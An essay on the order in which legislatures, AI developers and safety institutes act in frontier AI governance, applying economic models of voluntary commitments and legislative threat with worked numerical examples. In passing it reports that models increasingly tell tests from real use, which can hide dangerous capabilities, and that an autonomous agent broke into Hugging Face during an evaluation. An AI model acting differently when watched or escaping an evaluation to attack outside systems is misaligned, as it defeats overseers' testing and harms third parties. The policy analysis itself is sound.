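# Who acts first in frontier AI governance: legislatures, developers and safety institutes

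## Companies, safety institutes and legislatures as rule-makers

Frontier AI governance consists of the promises, tests and laws that apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and to the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Nearly all of it is recent. A government fact sheet copied on the Longterm Wiki records that seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. These were public promises that no law required the companies to make or keep. Since then, companies have written longer rules for themselves, governments have set up institutes to test models, and legislatures in Europe and the United States have passed laws.

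According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, most risk management was still voluntary at the start of 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. The report also describes a dilemma for governments, which may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for firm evidence. Companies and testing institutes also choose when to act, each watching the others, and the order in which all three act may decide whose rule developers end up following.

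### What each actor can do

A company's staff decide when to start training a model, which tests to run on it, who gets access and when to switch it off. They also see the results first, often before anyone outside the company knows the model exists. A company usually sets its rules in a safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A framework doesn't bind competitors, and it binds the company only loosely because the company can rewrite it.

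A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, usually without power to compel access or block a release. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An institute can find and publish a danger that the developer missed, but the company still decides what to do about the model. Testing, the institutes' main tool, is also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testing before release could miss a dangerous capability.

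Other arms of government face the same limits on access. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, but forbids any mandatory licence or preclearance, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). The National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough for the order to cover them. The White House had pulled a nearly identical draft in late May, after what Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes as an overnight pressure campaign by tech figures including Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, two companies whose models the government wanted to see.

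A legislature can compel companies to act and punish them if they don't. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House on 23 July 2026, would do both (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, but it would cover an operator offering such a system to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have to remain able to shut these systems down, and they would have to report incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

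Legislators lack inside knowledge. Lieu and Moran filed their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began in one of OpenAI's own evaluations and involved a model the company had not released. The bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in structured testing, so on a plain reading it might not have covered this breach.

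Legislatures are also slow. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft that would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". In early December there was still no consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Even if the SAFE AI Act, one of the strongest current proposals, became law, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this delay the bill's biggest problem.

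Legislatures mostly act through agencies, whose strength depends on the powers they are given. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six ways of governing AI, points out that the US Food and Drug Administration can recall a medical device, require new labelling and withdraw permission to sell. AISI and CAISI have no such powers, but the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. An institute with that power would be a regulator and would lose much of what makes institutes a separate kind of actor.

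### The effective standard

Companies, safety institutes and legislatures all write rules, so a developer may face several on the same point. The effective standard is the one that constrains what the developer does with its strongest model, whoever wrote it. One way to identify it is to ask whether the developer would behave differently if a given rule were removed.

Suppose a statute gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, and one company's framework promises a report within three. If the company reports within three days and would have taken longer without the promise, its framework is the effective standard. If it misses that deadline and reports on the fourteenth day because it fears the fine, the effective standard is the statute.

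Rost thinks the companies' voluntary commitments are the "actually operative governance mechanism" for the most capable systems, so he includes them among his six cases despite the objection that their weak design biases the result. He assumes this rather than measuring it, and some commitments would probably fail the deletion test. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord on safety controls with President Trump. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the companies already take some of its steps in some form or had promised them before, so deleting those steps might change very little.

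A rule can also have force without being written down. The June executive order forbids mandatory approval of models, yet Hashim and colleagues say that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If they are right, American developers already behave as though they need approval to release a model.

### Four senses of acting first

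"Who acted first?" has at least four answers, because an actor can be the first to announce a rule, to write its technical content (what to measure, how, and what counts as failing), to make it binding, or to enforce it.

At the US federal level in 2026, members of Congress proposed outside audits of frontier developers' safety controls before the companies promised them. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, would make developers submit to independent verification organisations, private auditors that government licenses or registers. In the White House accord of 29 September, each signatory company undertook to work with an independent external auditor.

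Neither text settled the technical content for the companies. The accord does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). So the first working definition of a passed audit will probably come from the companies and the auditors they pay. (Even the deadline has two possible authors. CNA, going by a White House statement, has the companies agreeing to it; Hashim and colleagues write that the White House's task force set it.)

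Making the rule binding at the federal level requires an act of Congress, and Congress had not passed one by early December. The accord leaves room for writing its voluntary steps into law: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". It carries no penalties. The nearest things to an enforcer are a committee of each company's own board, which is to meet by the end of January, and a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported the task force's creation in October. The bills now before Congress would give the job of enforcement to a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Two House members announced the rule first, and the companies are ahead in filling in its details. Congress would be the first to make it binding, and a Commerce regulator would be the first to punish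 a breach.

### Leaders, followers and backward induction

In a leader-follower game, the leader chooses first, and the follower sees that choice before making its own. The standard way to solve such a game is backward induction, which means working out how the follower would respond to each choice the leader could make, then finding the choice that leads to the outcome the leader prefers.

Here is an example with two moves and invented numbers. A company adopts either a strict safety framework, which lowers its payoff by 3, or a lax one, which has no effect on its payoff. The legislature sees the framework, then decides whether to pass a law. A law lowers the company's payoff by a further 8 under either framework. For the legislature, passing a law takes effort worth 4 and leaves harm to the public worth 1. Without a law, the harm is 3 under a strict framework and 10 under a lax one.

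The legislature moves last. If the company has adopted a lax framework, the legislature loses 4 + 1 = 5 by passing the law and 10 by doing nothing, so it passes the law. If the framework is strict, it still loses 5 by passing the law but only 3 by doing nothing, so it does nothing. The company can foresee both responses, so it adopts a strict framework, which leads to no law and a loss of 3, rather than a lax one, which leads to a law and a loss of 8.

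The outcome changes if the legislature moves first, with the same numbers. If it does nothing, the company has no reason to spend 3 and goes lax, causing a harm of 10. If it passes the law, its total loss is 5, so it passes the law. Changing only the order of moves therefore replaces the promise with a statute.

The result depends on the numbers. If the company moves first but passing a law takes an effort of 1 instead of 4, a law is worth passing even against a strict framework (2 against 3). The legislature will then pass one whatever the company does, so the company stays lax and saves the 3 it would lose by being strict.

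The first mover in such a game is the actor whose choice is fixed first, and the follower chooses after seeing that choice. So a framework that a company can withdraw as soon as Congress loses interest is not really a first move, however early the company published it, and a bill is not a first move until it passes.

### The main moves, July 2023 to December 2026

The table lists presidents and their staff as a fourth party, under "Executive". They can bring companies to a signing and give orders to agencies, but they don't make statutes. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) recounts that for a year the main attempts to override state AI laws came from an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. The privacy group EPIC argues that none of these can displace a state's law.

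Several entries concern federal preemption, the displacement of US state law by federal law. A federal floor displaces only weaker state rules, while a ceiling also displaces stricter ones. Preemption could affect many state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a count by the trade group CCIA, which wants a single national standard, of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The article also gives the dates of the main federal moves on state law.

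| Date | Actor | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 21 Jul 2023 | Companies, Executive | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| Nov 2023 | Institutes | The UK and US governments announce their AI safety institutes |
| May 2024 | Companies | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit |
| 1 Aug 2024 | Legislature (EU) | The EU AI Act enters into force |
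| Feb and Jun 2025 | Institutes | The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute; the US institute becomes CAISI |
| 1 Jul 2025 | Legislature (US Senate) | Senators vote 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill |
| 2 Aug 2025 | Legislature (EU) | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 29 Sep 2025 | Legislature (California) | A frontier AI safety law, SB 53, gains the governor's signature |
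| 11 Dec 2025 | Executive | Executive Order 14365 sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws |
| Dec 2025 | Legislature (New York) | The RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety law, gains the governor's signature |
| 20 Mar 2026 | Executive | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| 14 May 2026 | Legislature (Colorado) | A notice-based law replaces the state's AI Act of 2024 |
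| 2 Jun 2026 | Executive | An executive order invites developers to share models before release |
| 4 Jun 2026 | Legislators (US House) | Obernolte and Trahan release a draft that would preempt some state AI laws |
| 23 Jul 2026 | Legislators (US House) | Members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
| By Sep 2026 | Legislature (Illinois) | Illinois joins California and New York in having a frontier safety law |
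| 29 Sep 2026 | Companies, Executive | Six companies and President Trump sign the White House accord |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Legislators (US House) | Trahan outlines a FRONTIER Act with a federal floor |
| 3 Dec 2026 | Companies, Executive | The accord's signatories and the White House announce dates for auditors and controls |
| By 4 Dec 2026 | Legislators (US Congress) | The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act are on the table; none has passed |

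These dates show several sequences. In the company-first sequence, developers settle on a practice and a legislature later copies it, tightens it or decides that no law is needed. In the institute-first sequence, a government institute develops testing methods before anyone is legally required to pass its tests. In the law-first sequence, which the European Union followed, the statute comes before the technical standards that developers need in order to comply.

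In the last sequence, the override, a later legislature replaces an earlier one's law. Colorado rewrote its own 2024 act before any court had ruled on the suits against it. Congress may also override the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would have preempted state laws for three years. A Senate draft in September paired a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). But as of December, none of the three main frontier bills would displace stronger state laws.

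In between, Democrats won both houses of Congress, with majorities that take office in January 2027. They also took full control of six more states, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may move faster than Congress. If they do, there will be more state law in the way of a federal law by the time Congress passes one.

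## Models in which companies move first

A company may adopt a costly safety rule because it expects legislators to pass a law if it doesn't, as in the example with strict and lax frameworks. Economists use the term "preemption" for self-regulation that makes a law less likely. "Forestalling" is a clearer name because it avoids confusion with federal preemption. The legislative threat is how likely companies think it is that a binding law will pass if they do too little.

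In that example, the legislature could pass a law whenever it liked, at a fixed cost. In reality, somebody has to campaign for a law, and the campaign may fail. Economists have modeled what companies do in that situation, mostly in the case of pollution. Their models can be applied to AI by substituting safety for pollution control, although some of the assumptions don't carry over.

### Three stages

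The best-known model is in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998). Companies first commit to a level of voluntary pollution cuts. Consumers see this level and then decide whether to enter politics. Entering has a fixed cost, because people have to learn how the pollution affects them, find others who agree and settle on a plan. If they enter, both sides lobby, and their spending determines how much extra pollution control the government requires. Finally, the companies produce and sell, with costs that depend on the total amount of control, voluntary and mandatory.

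The model is solved backwards, as in any leader-follower game. Consumers and companies can work out how a given amount of control would affect profits and prices in the production stage. In the lobbying stage, each of them spends until another dollar of lobbying brings in only a dollar's worth of benefit. Voluntary control leaves consumers with less to gain, so they lobby less, while companies lobby harder because any further control would be more expensive for them. Companies anticipate these effects when they decide at the start whether to forestall the lobbying contest or let it happen.

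Forestalling can work because consumers have to campaign for a law but not for voluntary control. They will therefore accept less control if it is voluntary.

### The 10-unit example

Suppose a law would set safety at 10 units. If the public pays 3 to campaign for the law, it passes with probability 0.5, and if nobody campaigns it doesn't pass. Each unit of safety costs the companies 1 and is worth 1 to the public. (Maxwell and colleagues let lobbying determine how strict the law is. A fixed chance of a fixed law keeps the arithmetic short.)

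If the companies offer nothing, a campaign brings the public 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2. That's better than nothing, so the public campaigns and the companies expect to pay 5. Now suppose the companies first commit to a level *v*. The public gets *v* if it stays at home. If it campaigns, it gets 10 half the time and *v* the other half, because the commitment still holds when the law fails, and it pays 3 either way. Staying at home is at least as good when

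*v* ≥ 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × *v* − 3, which simplifies to *v* ≥ 4.

The companies therefore offer 4. They pay 4 instead of an expected 5, and the public gets 4 instead of a net 2. More generally, if a campaign costs *f* and succeeds with probability *p*, the companies need to offer 10 − *f*/*p*. They will make this offer if it is less than 10*p*, their expected cost if the public campaigns.

| Cost of a campaign | Chance of the law | Offer needed | What happens | Companies pay | Public gains |
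|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 10 | Campaign | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | Campaign | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4 | Companies offer 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | Companies offer 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 6.25 | Companies offer 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

When a campaign costs only 2, the public will campaign unless the companies offer at least 6. The companies prefer to risk a law, at an expected cost of 5, so they let the campaign happen. Both sides do worse than when a campaign costs 3, because the companies pay 5 instead of 4 and the public nets 3 instead of 4. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that governments should be careful about subsidising consumer groups, since campaigning could become so cheap that companies give up on self-regulation. The example shows a limit to that advice, because if campaigning is free, the public gets 5, which is more than the 4 it accepted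 from the companies when a campaign cost 3.

If a campaign costs consumers 5 or more, it isn't worth running even against companies that do nothing, so the companies do nothing. Maxwell and colleagues call these consumers "blockaded". An absence of voluntary safety measures is therefore hard to interpret, because the public may be too weak to threaten a law, or so strong that the companies no longer expect to prevent one.

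The last row could describe the months after a serious incident, such as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent. If the incident raises the chance of a law from 0.5 to 0.8, the companies have to offer 6.25 instead of 4. They still prefer this to an expected cost of 8.

### Why both sides can gain

In the example, the public gains even though the companies act to avoid a law. Each unit of safety costs the companies exactly what it is worth to the public, so the only waste is the 3 that the campaign costs. Forestalling the law saves that 3, of which the companies keep 1 and the public gets 2.

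Maxwell and colleagues prove more generally that if the public chooses not to campaign after companies make a binding voluntary commitment, it does better than it would have by campaigning against companies that had promised nothing. This is because the public could still campaign after the commitment, and would end up with a better result than if it had campaigned without one. The proof requires that one side's lobbying not have much effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. Otherwise, a commitment could weaken the public's position in the contest so much that the public ends up worse off.

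The public can also do better than it would by running an expensive campaign and still gain little. Maxwell and colleagues show that the contest itself produces less pollution control than would be best for society, partly because each of the many consumers would rather let the others pay for the lobbying. Forestalling may produce even less. In the example, if a campaign costs 4.9, the companies need to offer only 0.2, and the public accepts because campaigning would leave it with even less.

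When there are several companies, each would like its rivals to pay for forestalling regulation, because a company that does nothing still benefits if the others' efforts lead to a milder law. Companies acting separately can sometimes forestall regulation anyway, when the level of voluntary action needed is low enough that each would rather contribute than set off a campaign by refusing, but they can do so over a narrower range of campaign costs than companies acting together. Maxwell and colleagues therefore want antitrust law to let an industry coordinate its voluntary standards.

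### Promises that companies can withdraw

These models assume that the voluntary level is binding. In a footnote, Maxwell and colleagues say that a technology which isn't binding "has no commitment value and thus no strategic effect". A factory can bind itself by building cleaner equipment into its production line, and a logging company can do so by selling an environmental group the legal right to dictate how it logs, but an AI developer can rewrite its safety framework.

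In the 10-unit example, suppose the companies can drop their promise of 4 as soon as the public goes home. The public then expects to gain nothing by staying at home and 2 by campaigning, so it campaigns. The companies expect to pay 5, the same as if they had promised nothing.

This is too pessimistic if the public or a regulator can come back later and seek the law after all. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, studies this case. His regulator has no legal means of enforcing an agreement and can only punish a breach by turning to the legislature afterwards. The company keeps its promise if

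C(B) ≤ δ [C(L) + x(L)].

C(B) is the cost of keeping the promise, C(L) is the cost of complying with the law, and x(L) is what the company would spend on lobbying over the law. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the company gives to a later cost compared with the same cost today.

Leaving lobbying aside, the expected cost of the law in the 10-unit example is 5. A promise of 4 is worth keeping only if 4 ≤ 5δ, so δ must be at least 0.8. A company in a close race to release its next model may well give less weight than that to a law that might arrive in a few years. Because the punishment comes later, Glachant's company is willing to sign any agreement, however strict. It keeps only the easy ones, but signing a hard one and breaking it still postpones the law.

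The public also loses if the promise lapses once a campaign begins. The companies had to offer 4 because a binding commitment would have stayed in force even if the public campaigned and lost. Without that protection, the public can expect only the campaign's net value of 2, so an offer of 2 is enough to prevent a campaign. The companies would keep such a promise with a δ as low as 0.4, but they now get the whole saving of 3, and the public is no better off than if it had campaigned. Forestalling therefore benefits both sides only if the commitment survives a campaign against it.

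A revocable promise also lasts only as long as the threat behind it. If the chance of a law falls from 0.5 to 0.3, a campaign's expected benefit falls to 0.3 × 10 = 3, equal to its cost, and the companies can drop their promise without triggering a campaign. Developers do withdraw promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The assumption that promises are binding therefore fails for at least some of what developers publish. They could make their promises more binding by, for instance, giving an outsider a contractual right to stop a release.

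### Bargaining under a legislative threat

In the models so far, companies make an offer that the public can only accept or fight. In Segerson and Miceli (1997), *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, a regulator instead bargains with the polluter, and both know that a law may follow if they fail to agree. With a single company, there is always an agreement that benefits both.

In the 10-unit example, suppose a regulator bears the campaign's cost of 3 and the company has promised nothing in advance. The regulator will accept any level above 2, and the company any level below 5. If the chance of the law is 0.8, this range rises to between 5 and 8. Segerson and Miceli likewise find that a stronger threat generally leads to a stricter agreement. If a law is likely enough, the agreement can, but need not, reach the level that would be best for society. With several companies, free-riding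 makes an agreement less likely.

Segerson (2018) notes in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, a review of the later research, that some scholars conclude voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong threat of regulation. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) takes the chance of a law as given, so neither side can change it, whereas real companies lobby to influence it.

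Glachant's models include lobbying. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (2003), a green lobby and a polluters' lobby compete to influence the legislature, and their contest determines how likely the law is to pass. The result is always an agreement that improves on the law. In his 2004 model, the legislator cares about both public welfare and campaign contributions, and a polluter pays for a weaker law.

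Suppose the best level of safety is 10, the legislator gives equal weight to welfare and contributions, and the company's costs rise with the square of the safety level. In Glachant's model, the law then sets the level at 5. The company would spend as much on contributions as on complying with the law, so it would accept an agreement that set the level as high as about 7 to avoid both expenses. If the company is certain to keep its word, the agreement is better for the public than the law.

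If the company can break the agreement, its discount factor δ matters again. With these numbers, when δ is below 0.5, the strictest agreement the company would keep is weaker than the law. If the legislature is easy to lobby, the law it would pass is weak, which makes it easier for an agreement to improve on the law. But that law is also the only punishment for breaking the agreement, so the company has less reason to comply. Glachant finds that agreements improve most on the law when lobbyists have moderate influence.

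### When a negotiated agreement follows self-regulation

Developers can write their own frameworks and then negotiate with government. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) finds that self-regulation and negotiated agreements don't work well together.

In their model, a company first commits to some level of safety, which may be zero. A regulator who wants what is best for society then tries to negotiate an agreement with it. If they agree, the company complies and the regulator doesn't seek a law. One of their examples is the European Commission's agreements with car manufacturers on carbon dioxide emissions. If the talks fail, the regulator proposes a law. The law's chance of passing depends on how hard the regulator works to persuade the legislature, for instance by gathering evidence that the harm is real and that the industry can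 afford the remedy.

The regulator puts effort into getting a law passed until the burden of doing a little more would equal the benefit. That benefit depends on how far the law would improve on what the company already does, so the more the company does voluntarily, the less effort the regulator makes and the less likely the law becomes. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, companies forestall a law by satisfying the public, whereas here the company does so by giving the regulator less reason to fight for it.

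In this invented example, the law would again set safety at 10, and each unit is again worth 1 to the regulator. The company's total cost is now one-tenth of the square of the safety level, so the first units cost little and all ten together cost 10. Getting the law passed with probability *p* takes effort worth 10*p*². If the company has committed to *r* units, the regulator's best choice is *p* = (10 − *r*)/20.

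In the first case, the regulator cannot make agreements. If the company volunteers nothing, the regulator aims for a one-in-two chance of a law. The company's expected cost is then 5, and the regulator's result is 2.5, which is 5 units of expected safety minus 2.5 of effort. Volunteering 3.33 units minimizes the company's expected cost, at 4.07, and cuts the chance of a law to one in three. The regulator's result rises to 4.44, because safety no longer drops to zero when the law fails and the regulator spends less effort. Even with the same effort as before, the regulator would come out ahead. Fleckinger and Glachant show that self-regulation always raises welfare when no agreement can follow it.

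If the regulator can negotiate and is a strong bargainer, it can push the company until the company is indifferent between the agreement and the risk of a law. A company that has volunteered nothing faces an expected cost of 5 without an agreement, so it will agree to 7.07 units of safety. If it has volunteered 3.33 units, its expected cost falls to 4.07 and it will agree to only 6.38, so the public loses about 0.7 units. Volunteering early weakens the threat of a law at no extra cost to the company, because it has to provide those 3.33 units under the agreement anyway.

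A regulator with weak bargaining power gets no more from an agreement than the 2.5 it would get from seeking the law. The company then volunteers nothing, because doing so would only raise the minimum the regulator would accept.

| Situation | Company volunteers | Regulator's result | Company's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreements possible, no self-regulation | 0 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| No agreements possible | 3.33 | 4.44 | 4.07 |
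| Strong regulator negotiates, no self-regulation | 0 | 7.07 | 5.00 |
| Strong regulator negotiates | 3.33 | 6.38 | 4.07 |
| Weak regulator negotiates | 0 | 2.50 | 0.63 |

The damage doesn't depend on these numbers. When an agreement is coming, the company's final cost is the cost of the level it agrees to. It will therefore self-regulate beforehand only if doing so lowers that level, which leaves the public with less than if the company had waited for the negotiation.

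According to Fleckinger and Glachant, whether governments should give up negotiating depends on who bargains better. In the table, a ban on agreements would raise a weak regulator's result from 2.50 to 4.44 but cut a strong regulator's from 6.38 to 4.44. The ban would have to be in place before the company moves, because afterwards both sides prefer a deal to a fight over a law.

The result still holds if the company can also lobby the legislature. It doesn't hold if the regulator can influence only how strict the law is and not how likely it is to pass, in which case self-regulation makes no difference to welfare. The result also depends on the order of moves. In Lyon and Maxwell's *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2003), the regulator first tries to get a law passed and offers an agreement with a subsidy only if that fails. Fleckinger and Glachant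 point out that self-regulation raises welfare in that model.

Negotiation also changes the advice about letting companies coordinate. Fleckinger and Glachant extend their model to several companies that must all sign an agreement with a regulator that has all the bargaining power. One company lags behind, and the others volunteer exactly the level the agreement will set. Because the regulator needs the laggard's signature, the laggard's position determines the terms for everyone. If the companies could coordinate, they would choose one company to do nothing, and the agreement would be weaker still. Fleckinger and Glachant therefore prefer that a regulator deal with companies that have not coordinated beforehand, whereas Maxwell and colleagues favor coordination when no negotiation follows.

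### Do safety institutes' agreements fit the model?

Developers publish safety frameworks and make agreements with safety institutes. This looks like the harmful sequence but matches it poorly in several respects.

In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator and the company bargain over a level of safety that the company must then meet. An agreement that only gives a safety institute access to an AI model for testing sets no such level. In return for the company's agreement, the regulator in their model promises not to seek a law. A safety institute can't promise this because it doesn't control what legislators do. It also can't threaten to push a law through if talks fail, so it has no threat that a company could weaken by regulating itself.

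The White House accord of September 2026 is closer to the model, because the other party was a president, who can press Congress for a law or choose not to. But the accord leaves room for a later law, so the companies didn't get the protection that the model's agreement gives them. An institute would fit the model better if the ministry that ran it also drafted the bills, or if the institute had the powers that the SAFE AI Act would give CAISI.

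Institutes may matter more in the model's last stage, where the regulator has to persuade the legislature, largely with evidence of danger that institutes are set up to produce. Suppose that an institute's tests make it easier to argue for a law, so that passing it with probability *p* takes effort worth 6.25*p*² instead of 10*p*². If agreements aren't possible, the company in the numerical example now volunteers 5 units of safety instead of 3.33, without any negotiation by the institute, and the regulator's result rises from 4.44 to 6. This works only if the tests find something alarming and legislators hear about it. Reassuring results would make a law harder to pass and lower the company's offer.

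### Delay and concealment

The models above give a law only one chance to pass, but a company that forestalls a law may only postpone it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models how a company, a regulator and activists who can call a boycott interact over time. In this model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. In the 10-unit example, the public loses 6 units of safety for each year that a promise of 4 delays a law that would otherwise have passed.

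Who benefits from activism depends on whether a regulator is active. Without an active regulator, companies in Egorov and Harstad's model self-regulate to prevent or end a boycott, which helps activists and hurts companies. With one, companies self-regulate to forestall public regulation, and the combination of activism and self-regulation hurts activists and helps companies. If this carries over to AI, a campaign that persuades a developer to improve its framework could leave the campaigners worse off when a regulator is ready to act.

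The models also assume that everyone knows what safety costs. In frontier AI, developers know far more about this than legislators, and they may prefer to keep it that way. Suppose legislators would set the law at 10 if they thought safety was cheap, but at 6 if they thought it was expensive. If a campaign costs 3 and succeeds half the time, a law at 6 isn't worth fighting for, because the expected gain is 0.5 × 6 = 3, no more than the campaign costs. A company that seems to have high costs therefore doesn't need to offer anything. If it shows that strict safety is affordable, for example by adopting it, legislators aim for 10 and the company has to offer 4.

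A developer that could improve safety at low cost therefore has a reason not to show it, so a modest safety framework may reflect either high costs or a wish to hide low ones. If an auditor or safety institute could estimate these costs independently, developers would have much less reason to hide them.

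## Models of when a legislature should act

The models of forestalling explain what companies do while a law is only a possibility, but not when legislators should pass one. That decision is difficult partly because of Collingridge's dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): while a technology is new, nobody knows what effects it will have, and by the time people know, it is hard to change. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) describe how this could happen with AI. Regulators may learn how risky a system is only after many people have started using it, when it may be too late for rules to help much.

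### Acting now or a year from now

An example with invented numbers shows what the choice between legislating now and waiting depends on. Suppose a law imposes a burden of 4 on society and prevents harm worth 10 if the risk is real. Legislators assign probability *q* to the risk being real. If they wait a year, they will learn whether it is real and can pass the law only if it is needed, but the law will then prevent harm worth only 10 − *d*.

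Acting now is worth 10*q* − 4, because society pays the 4 whether or not the risk is real. Waiting is worth *q*(10 − *d* − 4), because society pays only if it is. Acting now is therefore better when

10*q* − 4 > *q*(6 − *d*), which simplifies to *q* > 4/(4 + *d*).

If a year's delay loses 2, legislators should act now only if they put the risk above 0.67. If it loses 6, they should act at anything above 0.4. (The threshold stays at 0.4 for larger losses, because a late law would then cost more than it saves and nobody would pass it.)

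The formula compares the loss of 4 from acting now if the risk is not real with the loss of *d* from waiting if it is. Waiting can therefore be better even when passing the law now has a positive expected value. For example, if *q* = 0.5 and *d* = 2, passing the law now has an expected value of 1, while waiting has an expected value of 2.

Only the losses that society can't recover from an unnecessary law count towards the threshold. If legislators could repeal the law after a year and recover 3 of the 4, the remaining loss would be 1, and the threshold for *d* = 2 would fall from 0.67 to 0.33. An expiry date makes recovery more likely. So does passing a law well before its duties begin, as the EU did with the AI Act, although the public has no protection in the meantime.

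Legislators also have less costly options than a full law, such as a disclosure law that would make developers publish their safety tests and report incidents. Suppose a disclosure law costs 0.5 and reveals the truth in six months instead of a year, so that a full law passed then loses only half of *d*. The disclosure law is then worth *q*(6 − *d*/2) − 0.5, and the best choice depends on *q* as follows.

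| Loss from waiting a year | Wait | Pass a disclosure law | Pass the full law now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | *q* below 0.5 | *q* from 0.5 to 0.7 | *q* above 0.7 |
| 6 | *q* below 0.17 | *q* from 0.17 to 0.5 | *q* above 0.5 |

In both rows, the disclosure law is mostly chosen where the legislature would otherwise do nothing. When delay would be very harmful, the law is worth passing even if legislators think the risk is probably not real.

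This assumes *d* is known, but in practice legislators have to guess it too. It includes the harm done during the year and the added difficulty of changing something people have come to depend on. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) note in *AI Safety and Competition* that switching AI providers becomes expensive once a system has learned a user's habits and become part of how an office works. They mention this to explain why companies want to release early, but it would also make a late law more disruptive.

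### The dispute over waiting for evidence

People who want legislators to wait usually argue that a law written in ignorance will be a bad one. Han and colleagues cite worries that strict rules would hold back useful technology and burden start-ups more than large companies, which can afford to comply. Another argument is that only use will reveal the risks. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who accepts that the risks are real but believes "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". Altman has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but some economic research supports the reasoning. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Gans shows that faster adoption can be justified if people learn about AI's harms by using it and can stop using it later. If people would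 learn about the danger just by waiting, there is a reason to delay adoption, as in a 2024 paper by Acemoglu and Lensman.

The argument against waiting is that it also determines what evidence gets collected. The calculation above assumed that legislators were certain to learn the truth after a year. Suppose instead that they learn it with probability *r*, with *q* = 0.5 and *d* = 2 as before. If they learn nothing, a late law would cost 4 and prevent expected harm of 0.5 × 8 = 4, so it isn't worth passing. Waiting is now worth 2*r*, against 1 for acting now, so legislators should wait only if they have a better than even chance of learning the truth.

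That chance depends largely on developers, who run most of the tests and choose which results to publish. In Choi and colleagues' model, a company that tests its product without releasing it keeps the results private. Legislators who pass nothing will see what companies disclose and what goes wrong in public, but a danger that shows up only in internal tests could stay hidden all year.

I find no symmetry here between the full law and the disclosure law.

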